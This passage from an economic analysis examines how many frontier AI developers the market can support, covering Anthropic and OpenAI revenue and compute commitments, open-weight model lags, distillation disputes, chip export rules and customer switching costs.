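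You and Bye give reasons why growth might slow and why it might continue. Coding agents became good enough for many programmers late in 2025, and the surge that followed may not be repeated. OpenAI's revenue rose more than tenfold after it released ChatGPT, then only tripled the following year. But better models may also open one new market after another, such as by completing large projects or doing office work outside programming. If revenue tripled every year, it would equal today's world economy in about six years, so either growth will slow before then or AI will have transformed the economy.

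Progress (better models) is distinct from diffusion (more people using existing models). If models stopped improving, revenue would probably keep growing for some time as more companies adopted them. Developers would have less reason to pay for research, so F could fall and the market could support more developers. The market would support the fewest developers if research kept producing better models but customers were slow to pay for them.

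Growth showed signs of slowing in the autumn. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)*, estimates Anthropic's monthly revenue from its quarterly total and its announced July run rate of $65 billion. That run rate implies about $5.4 billion for July, which leaves an average of only about $5.7 billion for August and September. Blodget suggests several possible causes, including a seasonal dip, a shortage of computing power, weaker demand and a shift to cheaper Chinese models.

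Sacra estimates a run rate of $80 billion at the end of October, or $6.7 billion a month, which suggests that growth then picked up, as Mowshowitz had expected. Even so, Anthropic's and OpenAI's latest run rates total about $130 billion, a quarter more than in August. If revenue kept growing at that pace, about 2.4-fold a year, and development costs kept tripling each year, N would fall from 3.5 to 1.8 in three years.

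### Price cuts

Lower prices reduce N by cutting both revenue and the share of it left after serving costs. In the example, developers earn $100 billion and spend $30 billion on serving customers. If they cut prices by 20% and customers buy the same amount, revenue falls to $80 billion, the money left for development falls from $70 billion to $50 billion, and N drops from 3.5 to 2.5. Customers would have to buy 40% more to bring N back to 3.5. If serving each request also became cheaper, a smaller increase would be enough.

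The effect on Anthropic has been modest so far. Nolan reports that lower prices on new models and discounts for large customers reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, or about 3% of the third-quarter total. If customers had bought as much at the old prices, Anthropic's adjusted operating margin would have been about 18% instead of 15%. That difference accounts for most of the decline from 19% in the second quarter, although Anthropic mainly blames expensive short-term computing. The lower prices probably caused some of the extra usage, so the cuts cost Anthropic less than this comparison implies.

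List prices are a poor guide to what customers pay on average, because Anthropic sells models at several prices. Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, while Sonnet 5.5 costs a fifth as much. If customers move from Sonnet to Fable, the average price they pay can rise even when Anthropic cuts both prices. Revenue can therefore grow for years while every list price falls, as long as customers keep finding work that justifies the more expensive models.

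### Computing that developers must pay for and revenue they may not get

Anthropic orders much of its computing years in advance but sells most of its output by the token. Of the $895.4 billion it has agreed to spend, $69.8 billion is due by the end of September 2027 and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, according to MarketWatch. The rest is due by 2045. Customers can often reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic had only $13.8 billion of future revenue under contract at the end of September, according to Sacra. The $69.8 billion due over the following year is five times that amount and slightly more than a full year of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

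Published totals differ. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) put the commitments at $518 billion in late September. Later counts include more equipment leases and newer contracts. Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud alone rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in a week, according to Rijo. Tully examined contracts worth $630 billion and found that Anthropic could not cancel about 70% of them by value.

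Such contracts turn a marginal cost into a fixed one. For example, a developer with $100 billion of revenue that spends $30 billion on serving customers and $50 billion on development would make a profit of $20 billion. If revenue fell by a fifth and the developer could return the computing capacity it no longer needed, its profit would fall to $6 billion. If it had to pay for that capacity anyway, it would make no profit.

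A developer with unused computers also has reason to cut prices, because answering one more request costs it almost nothing. If demand fell short for several developers at once, each would have reason to cut prices, and m would fall for all of them.

Anthropic accepts this risk partly because short-term commitments are expensive. It bought $5.0 billion of computing under them in the third quarter, about half the total, and warned that this cost significantly more than comparable computing under multi-year contracts. If the premium were 50%, long-term contracts would have saved it about $1.7 billion, enough to turn its operating loss into a profit. A developer that signed no long-term contracts could survive a slump more easily, but it would earn less in good years and might not find enough chips at any price.

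A developer can soften a slump by moving spare computers from serving customers to research, or by renting them out as SpaceX does. Renting would be hard if every developer had spare capacity at the same time. Anthropic is also offering lower prices to companies that promise to spend a minimum amount over several years. Kahn puts revenue guaranteed by contract at $10.8 billion in June. It therefore grew 28% by September, more slowly than quarterly revenue, which grew 47%.

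Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook estimated that Anthropic's value would fall from $1.42 trillion to $1.27 trillion if it had to spend more than $600 billion on AI resources before 2031 and its revenue didn't grow enough. The amount due by then is about $450 billion, though Anthropic is still signing contracts.

### Money from investors

Investors can keep more developers in the market than customers pay for. If they add $40 billion a year to the $70 billion in the example, developers can spend a total of $110 billion on development, and N rises from 3.5 to 5.5. If the investors then stop, only three developers can continue, even if technology and demand stay the same.

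Anthropic has plenty of outside money. It raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Mowshowitz calculates that by mid-2026 it had raised $141 billion in all and still had $131 billion on hand. Pejic counts another $107 billion from its stock market listing in November, including shares sold privately alongside the public offering. That amount would last about two and a half years at OpenAI's third-quarter rate of loss.

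A listed company can also sell more shares later. At a value of $1.5 trillion, Anthropic could pay for $20 billion of development by selling 1.3% of itself, while a company worth a tenth as much would have to sell 13%. Anthropic will need some of this money because it has begun to equip data centers itself. Tully notes that Anthropic's capital spending was only $482 million in the first half of 2026, and that chips and other equipment make up about 80% of a data center's cost.

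OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, but Parekh now expects it to sell shares in 2027. Pejic argues that the delay could do permanent damage. Interest rates have risen, investors can compare OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's accounts, and Anthropic's own offering valued it at about $1.5 trillion, below the hoped-for $2 trillion. OpenAI might have to accept a price below its private valuation, which would raise less cash and could discourage later investors. Pejic concludes that access to capital has become a durable advantage for Anthropic and Google.

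That conclusion is premature. Anthropic raised most of its early money without a listing, and its single private round in May was larger than OpenAI's annual losses at the third-quarter rate. OpenAI could also raise money privately, or persuade suppliers to accept shares or later payment. Its loss per dollar of revenue is also falling, but its total loss is still growing, and private investors will notice that as readily as public ones. Google depends less on either group because it can pay for Gemini from the profits of its other businesses. The formula therefore limits independent developers more than it limits the whole market.

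### Figures that would separate the four views

Anthropic now has to report its results every quarter, which will regularly supply some of the missing numbers. The most useful is revenue per dollar of computing. If it stays at $1.72 and Anthropic spends at least the $69.8 billion on computing already due by September 2027, its revenue over that year should be at least $120 billion. A much lower figure would mean that costs were growing faster than revenue, which would support the view that only a few developers will survive. The evidence for that view would be stronger if a developer with competitive models then stopped training them because it could not raise the money. Combined revenue for Anthropic and OpenAI above $300 billion a year by August 2027 would continue the threefold growth, and would leave room for a third or fourth independent developer if F grew more slowly.

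If models are becoming interchangeable, the effect of price cuts should grow well beyond 3% of Anthropic's quarterly revenue, and its margin after serving costs should fall on frontier models as well as older ones. A high margin and rising sales fees would instead suggest that the cloud companies are taking more of the revenue.

The view that AI-run research will let a leader pull away implies that the leader's revenue should keep growing faster than its rivals', even when they spend as much on development. Testing this requires comparable figures for research spending, which only Anthropic has begun to publish. OpenAI's prospectus, if it appears in 2027, should show how the company divides its costs between research and serving customers. That would allow the first direct comparison of what two independent developers spend to stay at the frontier.

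## How long a technical lead lasts

A developer can charge the most for a model before its rivals match it, so the length of a lead affects how much the developer can spend on the next model. Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones range from just over one month to ten months. Much of the variation between estimates comes from which tests people use and which dates they compare.

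### How to measure a lag

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Raschka (2026) compared models using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. For each open model, Raschka measured the time from the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high to the day the open model's developer published its weights (the trained parameters).

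| Open-weight model | Weights published | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 days |

On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was still Kimi K3.1 Pro. It scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Kimi's lag had grown from 64 days at its release to 93 because no better open model had come out in the 29 days since. If a developer releases a model every 100 days, and each is 64 days behind when it comes out, the lag grows to 164 days just before the next release and averages 114 days, nearly twice the lag at release.

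Lags measured from public releases are too short when the leading developer already had an equally capable model that it hadn't released publicly. Amazon's Ergo matched the level of Claude Fable 5 six months after Anthropic released Fable 5 in June. But *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) estimates that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners on April 7, was about as capable as Fable 5. Counting from that date, Ergo was almost eight months behind. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from February 24, and counting from then would make the lag more than nine months.

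Raschka's method gives the age of the closed model that an open model has just matched. Estimating how long an open model will need to match today's best closed model requires a forecast. In July 2026, scaling01 expected Moonshot to match Mythos Preview in late December, eight and a half months after its launch. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro had already passed Fable 5 by November 4, about seven months after Mythos Preview's launch. This is only a rough check on the forecast because scaling01 used a different index.

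### Why the choice of test matters

Z.ai, a Beijing developer, released its open-weight GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and several groups compared it with older closed models. The table uses results from yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), and *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The CAISI assessment also quotes Z.ai's own claim.

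| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's comparison on coding | between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | two months or less |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI's short cybersecurity tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI's tests of overall capability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI's simulated attacks on networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | almost 7 months |

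Developers tend to do best on the tests they report themselves. DeepSeek's V4 Pro model was about two months behind the frontier in April 2026 by the company's own figures, but eight months behind according to CAISI (2026). V4 Pro scored 90% on a public set of science questions, close to GPT-5.5's 96%. On a programming test that CAISI had kept private, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, so it could not have picked the ones on which V4 Pro did badly.

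*How far behind are open models* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models trailing by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers may have trained on the public questions or similar ones. Some of the difference could also come from faults at the outside companies that often host open models during private tests. Such faults cannot explain CAISI's result, because CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on servers it controlled and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores.

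Lags also differ by skill. Epoch AI's four-month average is for general capability, while its *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for cybersecurity and about seven for working out furniture assembly from photographs.

Mixing these figures can mislead. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which rivaled the best American models on important benchmarks. But those benchmarks did not measure cyber capabilities, and Amodei's estimate may well have been right. When UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested K3 on 41 software flaws, it never gained full control of the target program, while the best closed models did so on about 20.

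SemiAnalysis objects to measuring every model with one set of tests. Benchmarks are designed to tell current models apart, and they become less useful once most models do well on them. Old models, meanwhile, all score near zero on a hard new benchmark. SemiAnalysis therefore used separate tests for three periods, in which developers concentrated on larger training runs, then reasoning, then agents. With each new period, the time open models took to match the period's first leading closed model halved.

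*How far behind are open models*, by contrast, found that the gap was smallest around January 2025 and had grown since. SemiAnalysis timed how long open models took to match the closed model that began each period, while the other study also counted the levels that later closed models reached. Both findings could therefore be true if open models matched the first agents quickly but took longer to match later ones.

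The evidence does not yet show whether lags are growing or shrinking, and even the direction of the trend depends on the index. When scaling01 extrapolated the trends as of July 2026, the projection had Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, but never on Epoch AI's index.

### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

The best-known case of a follower catching up cheaply is DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024. It performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on many benchmarks. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which cost $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. *LLMs4All* (2025) compares this with estimates of $50 million to $100 million for GPT-4.

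DeepSeek stated that its cost figure for V3 excluded earlier research and trial runs. The figure also excluded salaries and the cost of training another DeepSeek model, from whose outputs V3 learned some of its reasoning. It covered only one successful training run, so a new developer could not have built V3 for that amount.

The figure is plausible for that one run. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to predict 2.5 million chip-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. V3 took relatively little compute to train partly because it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token.

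GPT-4 was also 21 months older. If the computing needed for a given capability halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a model that cost $50 million to $100 million when GPT-4 came out would have cost $8 million to $16 million by December 2024. DeepSeek's model cost less than that and was more capable than GPT-4, but the existing trend accounts for most of the apparent saving.

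DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, in January 2025. It performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, which had been available in preview for 130 days. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about a tenth of the computing used for o1, though its figure for o1 is speculative. The release unsettled stock markets, and several other Chinese developers then published the weights of their own models. Baidu, previously committed to closed models, cited DeepSeek when it switched to open ones.

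R1 did much less damage to the leaders' sales. Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined run-rate revenue more than quadrupled in 2025. SemiAnalysis writes that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, though that is surely an exaggeration. DeepSeek also fell further behind the frontier, as CAISI's test of V4 Pro showed. In August 2026, DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

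### What keeps followers close

Followers benefit from published research, from researchers who change jobs and from the falling cost of any given capability. DeepSeek described V3's design in detail, so anyone could copy it, including the leaders. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models.

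Copying takes time. According to Epoch AI, a follower that understood a new method on the day it appeared might still need three months to train a model with it. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out only 64 days after the closed model it matched, so Moonshot had probably developed much of its model independently or learned of the methods earlier.

Followers also have much less computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as Z.ai and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, combined. The two Chinese companies used far more of their computing for experiments than for final training runs, so they were still paying for research despite copying. Followers may also find it hard to keep their researchers. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

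Distillation is the most disputed source of help. It takes little data. Researchers can pass on R1's reasoning skills with about 4 billion tokens of its output, and Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude. Smaller student models lose more of the original's skill. On a mathematics competition, R1 scored 80%, a student with 32 billion parameters scored 73%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 29%. To gain reasoning skills across many kinds of task, a follower probably also needs to run its own reinforcement learning.

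### The dispute over distillation

On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). Anthropic had already accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distillation, and the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model (The Decoder, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*).

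In talks in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. It is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers' use of outputs to build competing models. The accusation is therefore mainly about breaking those terms on a large scale.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' outputs. An unnamed US official said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

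The public evidence cannot settle this. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3's weakness at cyberattacks supports the accusation, but Moonshot may have trained it less for such work. Scaling01 notes that Chinese models' scores began rising faster than American ones between August and October 2025. Distillation could explain that, but followers may also find it easier to improve once leaders have shown what is possible.

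A rough calculation suggests that distillation could greatly shorten a technical lead, even if it cannot make up for a leader's much larger supply of computing. Suppose distillation cuts the computing a follower needs by two-thirds, and the follower's better methods and growing budget together multiply its effective computing tenfold a year. Without distillation, the follower would need almost six more months to catch up, so a four-month lag would become almost ten months.

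### Access to chips

Chinese developers have been able to use Nvidia chips without importing them by renting capacity in data centers abroad. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires a license for advanced chips used in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

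Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). Going from six months between releases to twelve would add three months to Moonshot's average lag, even if each new model were as close to the frontier on release as before. With fewer chips, each new model would probably be further behind the frontier on release, which would increase the average lag further.

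The effect may be smaller in practice, because the government may grant some licenses and companies may smuggle chips or evade the rule. Reuters notes that distillation could also undercut the chip controls by letting Chinese developers draw on capabilities that American companies have already paid to build. Epoch AI expected in April that export controls would keep the gap from narrowing much for two or three years, but was less sure about later years because China may catch up in making chips.

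### Opening and closing weights

The lag of open-weight models also depends on which developers publish their weights. If Moonshot and Z.ai stopped publishing theirs, the measured lag would grow even if both kept improving at the same pace.

Developers have repeatedly changed their minds about releasing model weights. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in a July 2024 essay, but in April 2026 Meta released its new leading model, Muse Spark, without the weights. It has since published a version called Muse Spark Open. Mozilla was probably referring to this version when it wrote in September that a major US developer had returned to open weights in the previous six weeks. Amazon followed with Ergo in December. Alibaba, long one of the main suppliers of open models, has moved toward closed releases.

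Mozilla also reports that Washington debated a ban during the same six weeks and decided against one. Depending on its terms, a ban could have stopped American companies from publishing new weights or selling access to open models, but it could not have recalled the copies people had already downloaded.

Some developers now publish weights but limit what other companies can do with them. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) explains that companies that run Kimi K3 or Muse Spark Open for customers need a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a permissive license in June, but in August it added a condition for very large companies to the license for GLM-5.3. If courts enforce such terms, Moonshot, which develops Kimi, could collect a share of what hosting companies earn from its models, which would help pay for its next model.

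### Leads among the closed developers

Leads among the closed developers are much shorter. On Epoch AI's published scores, Google took first place with Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, 2025. OpenAI passed it 23 days later, Google regained the lead 70 days after that, and OpenAI took it back after another 14 days. The differences were often smaller than the margin of error, so these models are better described as level.

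Raschka's method gives similar results when applied to Epoch AI's scores. Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, was 56 days behind the first closed model to reach its level, and Meta's Muse Spark was 62 days behind. Kimi K2.6, an open model released the same month, was 153 days behind.

In July 2026, Anthropic looked as if it might pull well ahead of its competitors. Scaling01 estimated that scores for Anthropic's models on Epoch AI's index were rising by 25 points a year, compared with 14 for OpenAI's. By November, the two companies' best public models were level again. Closed developers also do not always lead open ones. Scaling01 found that Google had fallen behind the best Chinese developers on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

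A closed developer therefore usually has a few weeks before another closed developer matches its model and a few months before an open one does. The open model is likely to push prices down more, because several companies can sell it.

### Signs of a growing lag

If nobody releases a better open-weight model than Kimi K3.1 Pro by the end of February 2027, the lag on Raschka's index will reach 180 days, longer than any lag at release in the first table. One late release could be an accident, but two or three in a row would suggest a trend. If an open model matches Claude Fable 5.2's score of 368 by mid-March 2027, the lag will be about four months, the average in early 2026, but if that takes until the summer, the lag will have roughly doubled.

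Private tests would give stronger evidence, especially if AISI and CAISI keep using the same ones. Long tasks deserve separate attention because, when progress speeds up, the gap in capability can widen even if the time lag stays constant.

Comparing followers would help identify the cause of a growing lead. If Chinese developers fell further behind while Amazon and Meta did not, the chip rule would be a likely explanation, though tighter limits on distillation could have the same effect. If Amazon and Meta also fell further behind, the leaders' larger budgets or their use of AI in research would be more likely causes.

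## Whether customers stay with one developer

A developer that matches the leader's model gains revenue from doing so only if customers can switch. If switching costs them a lot, the leader can keep charging more after its rivals catch up.

A business has reason to move when

s × B × T > K

Here B is the customer's monthly bill, s is the share of the bill it would save by switching, T is the number of months until its current supplier matches the offer, and K is the switching cost. Suppose a company pays $100,000 a month and a rival would do the same work for 20% less. If the current supplier will match that price in four months, the company saves only $80,000 by moving, so it would not move if the switching cost were $100,000. When developers catch up with each other quickly, customers have less to gain from moving.

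### What ties a business to a model

Besides tailoring its instructions to one model, a company connects the model to its own software and teaches employees to work with it. Rojas (2026), in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*, writes that managers would rather extend a contract than retrain a team that has built its tests and review process around one coding assistant. Nordqvist (2026), in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*, notes that businesses must also consider a new supplier's security and administrative controls. Neither article measures how much time or money switching takes.

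According to *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026), developers use different formats for letting a model call outside tools, so a customer that switches developers needs new adapter code. Exporting a model's stored memory also costs money. These switching costs could grow even as the price per token falls.

One cost of switching models is easy to measure. A model has to process a conversation's whole history before each answer, but a developer can cache that processing and charge much less for text the model has already handled. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) compares the charge for a history that a DeepSeek model had cached with the charge for sending the same history to a Qwen model for the first time. At 100,000 tokens, the Qwen charge was about 25 times as high. The difference came from losing the cache, since DeepSeek would have charged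 even more than Qwen without it. The customer pays this extra charge only once. If an agent makes 300 requests at one cent each, switching models midway adds about 24 cents to a $3 job, assuming both models charge the same for cached text.

Developers can also use prices to keep customers, as Anthropic does with its discounts for multi-year commitments. The Information pointed out that businesses could cancel ChatGPT or Claude because Google bundles Gemini with Workspace. A company that already pays for Gemini will buy another chatbot only if the improvement over Gemini is worth that chatbot's full price.

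### What makes it easier to leave

Many business customers can leave with little or no notice. A shared protocol called MCP lets different models connect to the same tools, which reduces the work of switching. Routing services reduce it further. OpenRouter, for example, gives programmers one interface to hundreds of models and lets them name a substitute to use if their first choice fails. Keeping the option to switch is also fairly cheap. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenRouter charges 5.5% on the credits customers buy.

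Some large companies have built similar systems themselves. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) describes a portal that JPMorgan designed to avoid depending on one developer, which gives more than 200,000 employees access to outside models. Goldman Sachs' assistant works with models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Smaller companies sometimes switch developers completely. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026).

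Closed models processed about 80% of tokens on OpenRouter in mid-2025 despite their much higher prices. The same paper treats this as evidence of switching costs, but OpenRouter removes most of the technical work of switching, so its customers probably thought the closed models were better. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, also finds that price alone explains little about usage. By October 2026 closed models had only about 30% of paid tokens there, so usage shifted as open models improved.

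Companies often add a supplier without dropping the old one. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* cites figures showing that only 11% of teams changed provider in a year, while the share of businesses using at least three families of models rose from 68% to 81%. Demirer and colleagues found that about half of the companies buying models through Microsoft's Azure cloud used more than one in mid-2025, up from a quarter two years earlier, but most of these companies still gave over 90% of their usage to a single model. Nearly all the widely used models on Azure were OpenAI's, so this is weak evidence of how companies divide work between developers.

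### Three measures of business customers

Anthropic received 55% of business spending on model APIs in 2026, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%, according to Menlo Ventures' annual report *2026* (2026), published in November. Menlo, a venture capital firm that is an investor in Anthropic, combined a survey of nearly 400 US decision-makers with its own model of the market. The 9% understates Google's position because API spending leaves out bundled sales of Gemini.

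Ramp, which handles corporate cards and bills, counts how many US businesses pay each developer each month. Its sample had more than 70,000 companies in the summer. The table combines figures from Kitson (2026), *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*; Marshall (2026), *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*; and Kharazian (2026), *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*. The September figures are calculated from the changes reported for October.

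| Share of Ramp's businesses paying | May | July | August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 41% | almost 44% | 43.8% | 43.7% | 44.8% |
| OpenAI | 39% | about 40% | 39.8% | 40.6% | 40.6% |

In late August, Kitson reported that OpenAI was regaining ground and growing faster than Anthropic. But in the full August count, Anthropic gained slightly more customers than OpenAI. OpenAI narrowed the gap by about a point in September and lost that point again in October. Its gains were clearer in spending. In the week of September 7, OpenRouter's customers spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time since February 2024.

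Ramp's count misses many large companies, which use other payment systems or buy models through cloud companies. It also misses much of the competition between developers, because many businesses pay more than one. In October, 56.8% of the businesses paid for some AI product, 44.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, so at least 28.6%, or half of those that bought AI, paid both. A company that moves nearly all its work from one to the other still counts as a customer of both. Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, finds that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, so a few hundred companies could change which developer leads in spending while hardly changing the count.

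An August survey by VentureBeat, a technology news site, is weak evidence that OpenAI's business customers are more committed than Anthropic's. It asked companies about the platforms on which they build agents. Of 75 companies that used OpenAI's platform, 52 (69%) made it their main one, compared with 17 of 45 (38%) for Anthropic's. If these were random samples, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 59% to 80% and 24% to 52%, and chance alone would be unlikely to explain the gap. But the respondents chose to take part, and many worked at mid-sized companies outside technology. The survey's leading platform also kept changing, from Microsoft's in the spring to Anthropic's in June, Microsoft's again in July and OpenAI's in August. Companies can hardly rebuild their systems that often, so most of the change probably came from differences in who answered.

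### How Anthropic overtook OpenAI

At the end of 2023, OpenAI's models still accounted for 69% of spending on generative AI. Programmers on OpenRouter were among the first to favor Anthropic, and from early 2024 they spent more on its models than on OpenAI's. Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic received 40% of business API spending in 2025 and OpenAI 27%. By May 2026, more businesses on Ramp paid Anthropic than OpenAI, and Anthropic's total revenue passed OpenAI's in the second quarter.

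Fewer customers had to switch developers for the leader to change than it seems. Menlo Ventures estimates that all business spending on AI grew 5.4-fold in a year. If API spending grew at the same rate, each developer's sales changed as follows.

| | Share of API spending, 2025 | Share, 2026 | Growth in sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% | 55% | 7.4-fold |
| OpenAI | 27% | 31% | 6.2-fold |
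| Google | 21% | 9% | 2.3-fold |

Google lost more than half its share while its sales more than doubled, which could have happened without any customer leaving. Over 80% of the spending in 2026 was new, so the shares mostly reflect where companies put additional money. They are good evidence that an early lead does not guarantee later sales, but much weaker evidence about whether existing customers leave.

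Evidence from individual releases is mixed. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, its use on OpenRouter grew almost exactly as fast as use of the previous Sonnet fell. Demirer and colleagues saw little effect on GPT-4o or Gemini. Customers apparently upgraded without changing developer. Yet Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of OpenRouter's usage at some point in 2025.

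Switching between developers is easier to detect when total spending grows slowly. *Addressing myths on business AI spend* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that in November 2026, Ramp customers' spending on models rose only 0.6%, while their spending on OpenAI fell 6.2% and their spending on Anthropic rose 5.5%. Market growth cannot explain a fall at one developer and a rise at the other. Some companies probably moved work from OpenAI to Anthropic, though a single month that includes Thanksgiving is limited evidence.

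### Consumers

A consumer can cancel a subscription without a security review or new software. ChatGPT has the largest US audience, followed by Gemini and then Claude, but few people pay for any of them. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) found that 2.4% of US consumers paid OpenAI in April 2026 and 0.5% paid Anthropic. Consumer subscribers matter most to OpenAI, which earned about 60% of its revenue from them at the beginning of the year.

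Egan and colleagues studied card records, with a main sample of 82 million consumers. Only 20% to 45% of subscribers were still paying after a year, depending on the developer. More people switched around major releases, and paying for several services became less common as each service could do more. In their statistical model of demand, consumers cared much more about having an AI service than about which one they had. The researchers conclude that developers will have limited power to raise prices unless one reaches a quality the others cannot match.

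Other data suggest subscribers are more loyal. Earnest Analytics' *ChatGPT and Anthropic top paid AI Tools by retention* reports that 74% of paying ChatGPT customers remained after three quarters, equivalent to about 67% after a year. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* used emailed receipts to follow about 41,000 people who paid for ChatGPT but not Claude. After six months, 80% were still subscribers, equivalent to about 65% after a year. The next table shows how much this disagreement matters for a $20 subscription if the same share of remaining customers leaves each month.

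| Still paying after a year | Average length of subscription | Revenue per subscriber |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 months | $160 |
| 45% | 16 months | $310 |
| 65% | 28 months | $570 |

YipitData may overstate loyalty because it can miss cancellations and because many people already subscribed on a given date tend to stay. Card records may understate loyalty because some customers return later or start paying another way.

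A cancellation also does not show where the customer went. YipitData has better evidence from 2,439 people who paid for both ChatGPT and Claude in December 2025. Six months later, about two-thirds still paid for both, 25% paid only for Claude and 5% paid only for ChatGPT. People who kept only one usually kept Claude, but everyone in this group had already decided that Claude was worth paying for.

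Free users have even less reason to choose just one app, because adding another costs nothing, while many people who pay will want only one subscription. A study of app-store data through December 2025, summarized by the University of Maryland's Smith School, found that big launches tended to enlarge the whole category and took few users from rivals.

Google may be able to give customers a stronger reason to stay. In early 2026 it began connecting Gemini to users' Gmail, photos, YouTube and search history (Lisa 2026, *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*). If people value answers based on years of their own email, Gemini's subscribers should start staying longer than ChatGPT's.

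### Whether agents will tie customers down

An agent that works inside a company's systems needs access rights, connections to databases and records of earlier work. It also needs a software layer that controls which agents can run and what each can access. If a developer supplies that layer, a customer who leaves may have to replace much more than the model. In VentureBeat's survey, 26% of 169 respondents expected a model provider to run the layer by the end of 2026, and another 33% expected to combine a provider's system with an outside one. Marshall reports that their most common worry about giving a provider control was that it would limit their choice of models and tools.

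But agents can also do much of the work of switching. They can rewrite instructions, adapt the code that connects a model to other software, and run the company's tests on both models. In the example at the start of this section, reducing the switching cost from $100,000 to $40,000 would let the company recover it in two months and save money overall. A developer that wanted the account might do the migration for free. People would still have to approve the new supplier's security and learn which mistakes its model tends to make.

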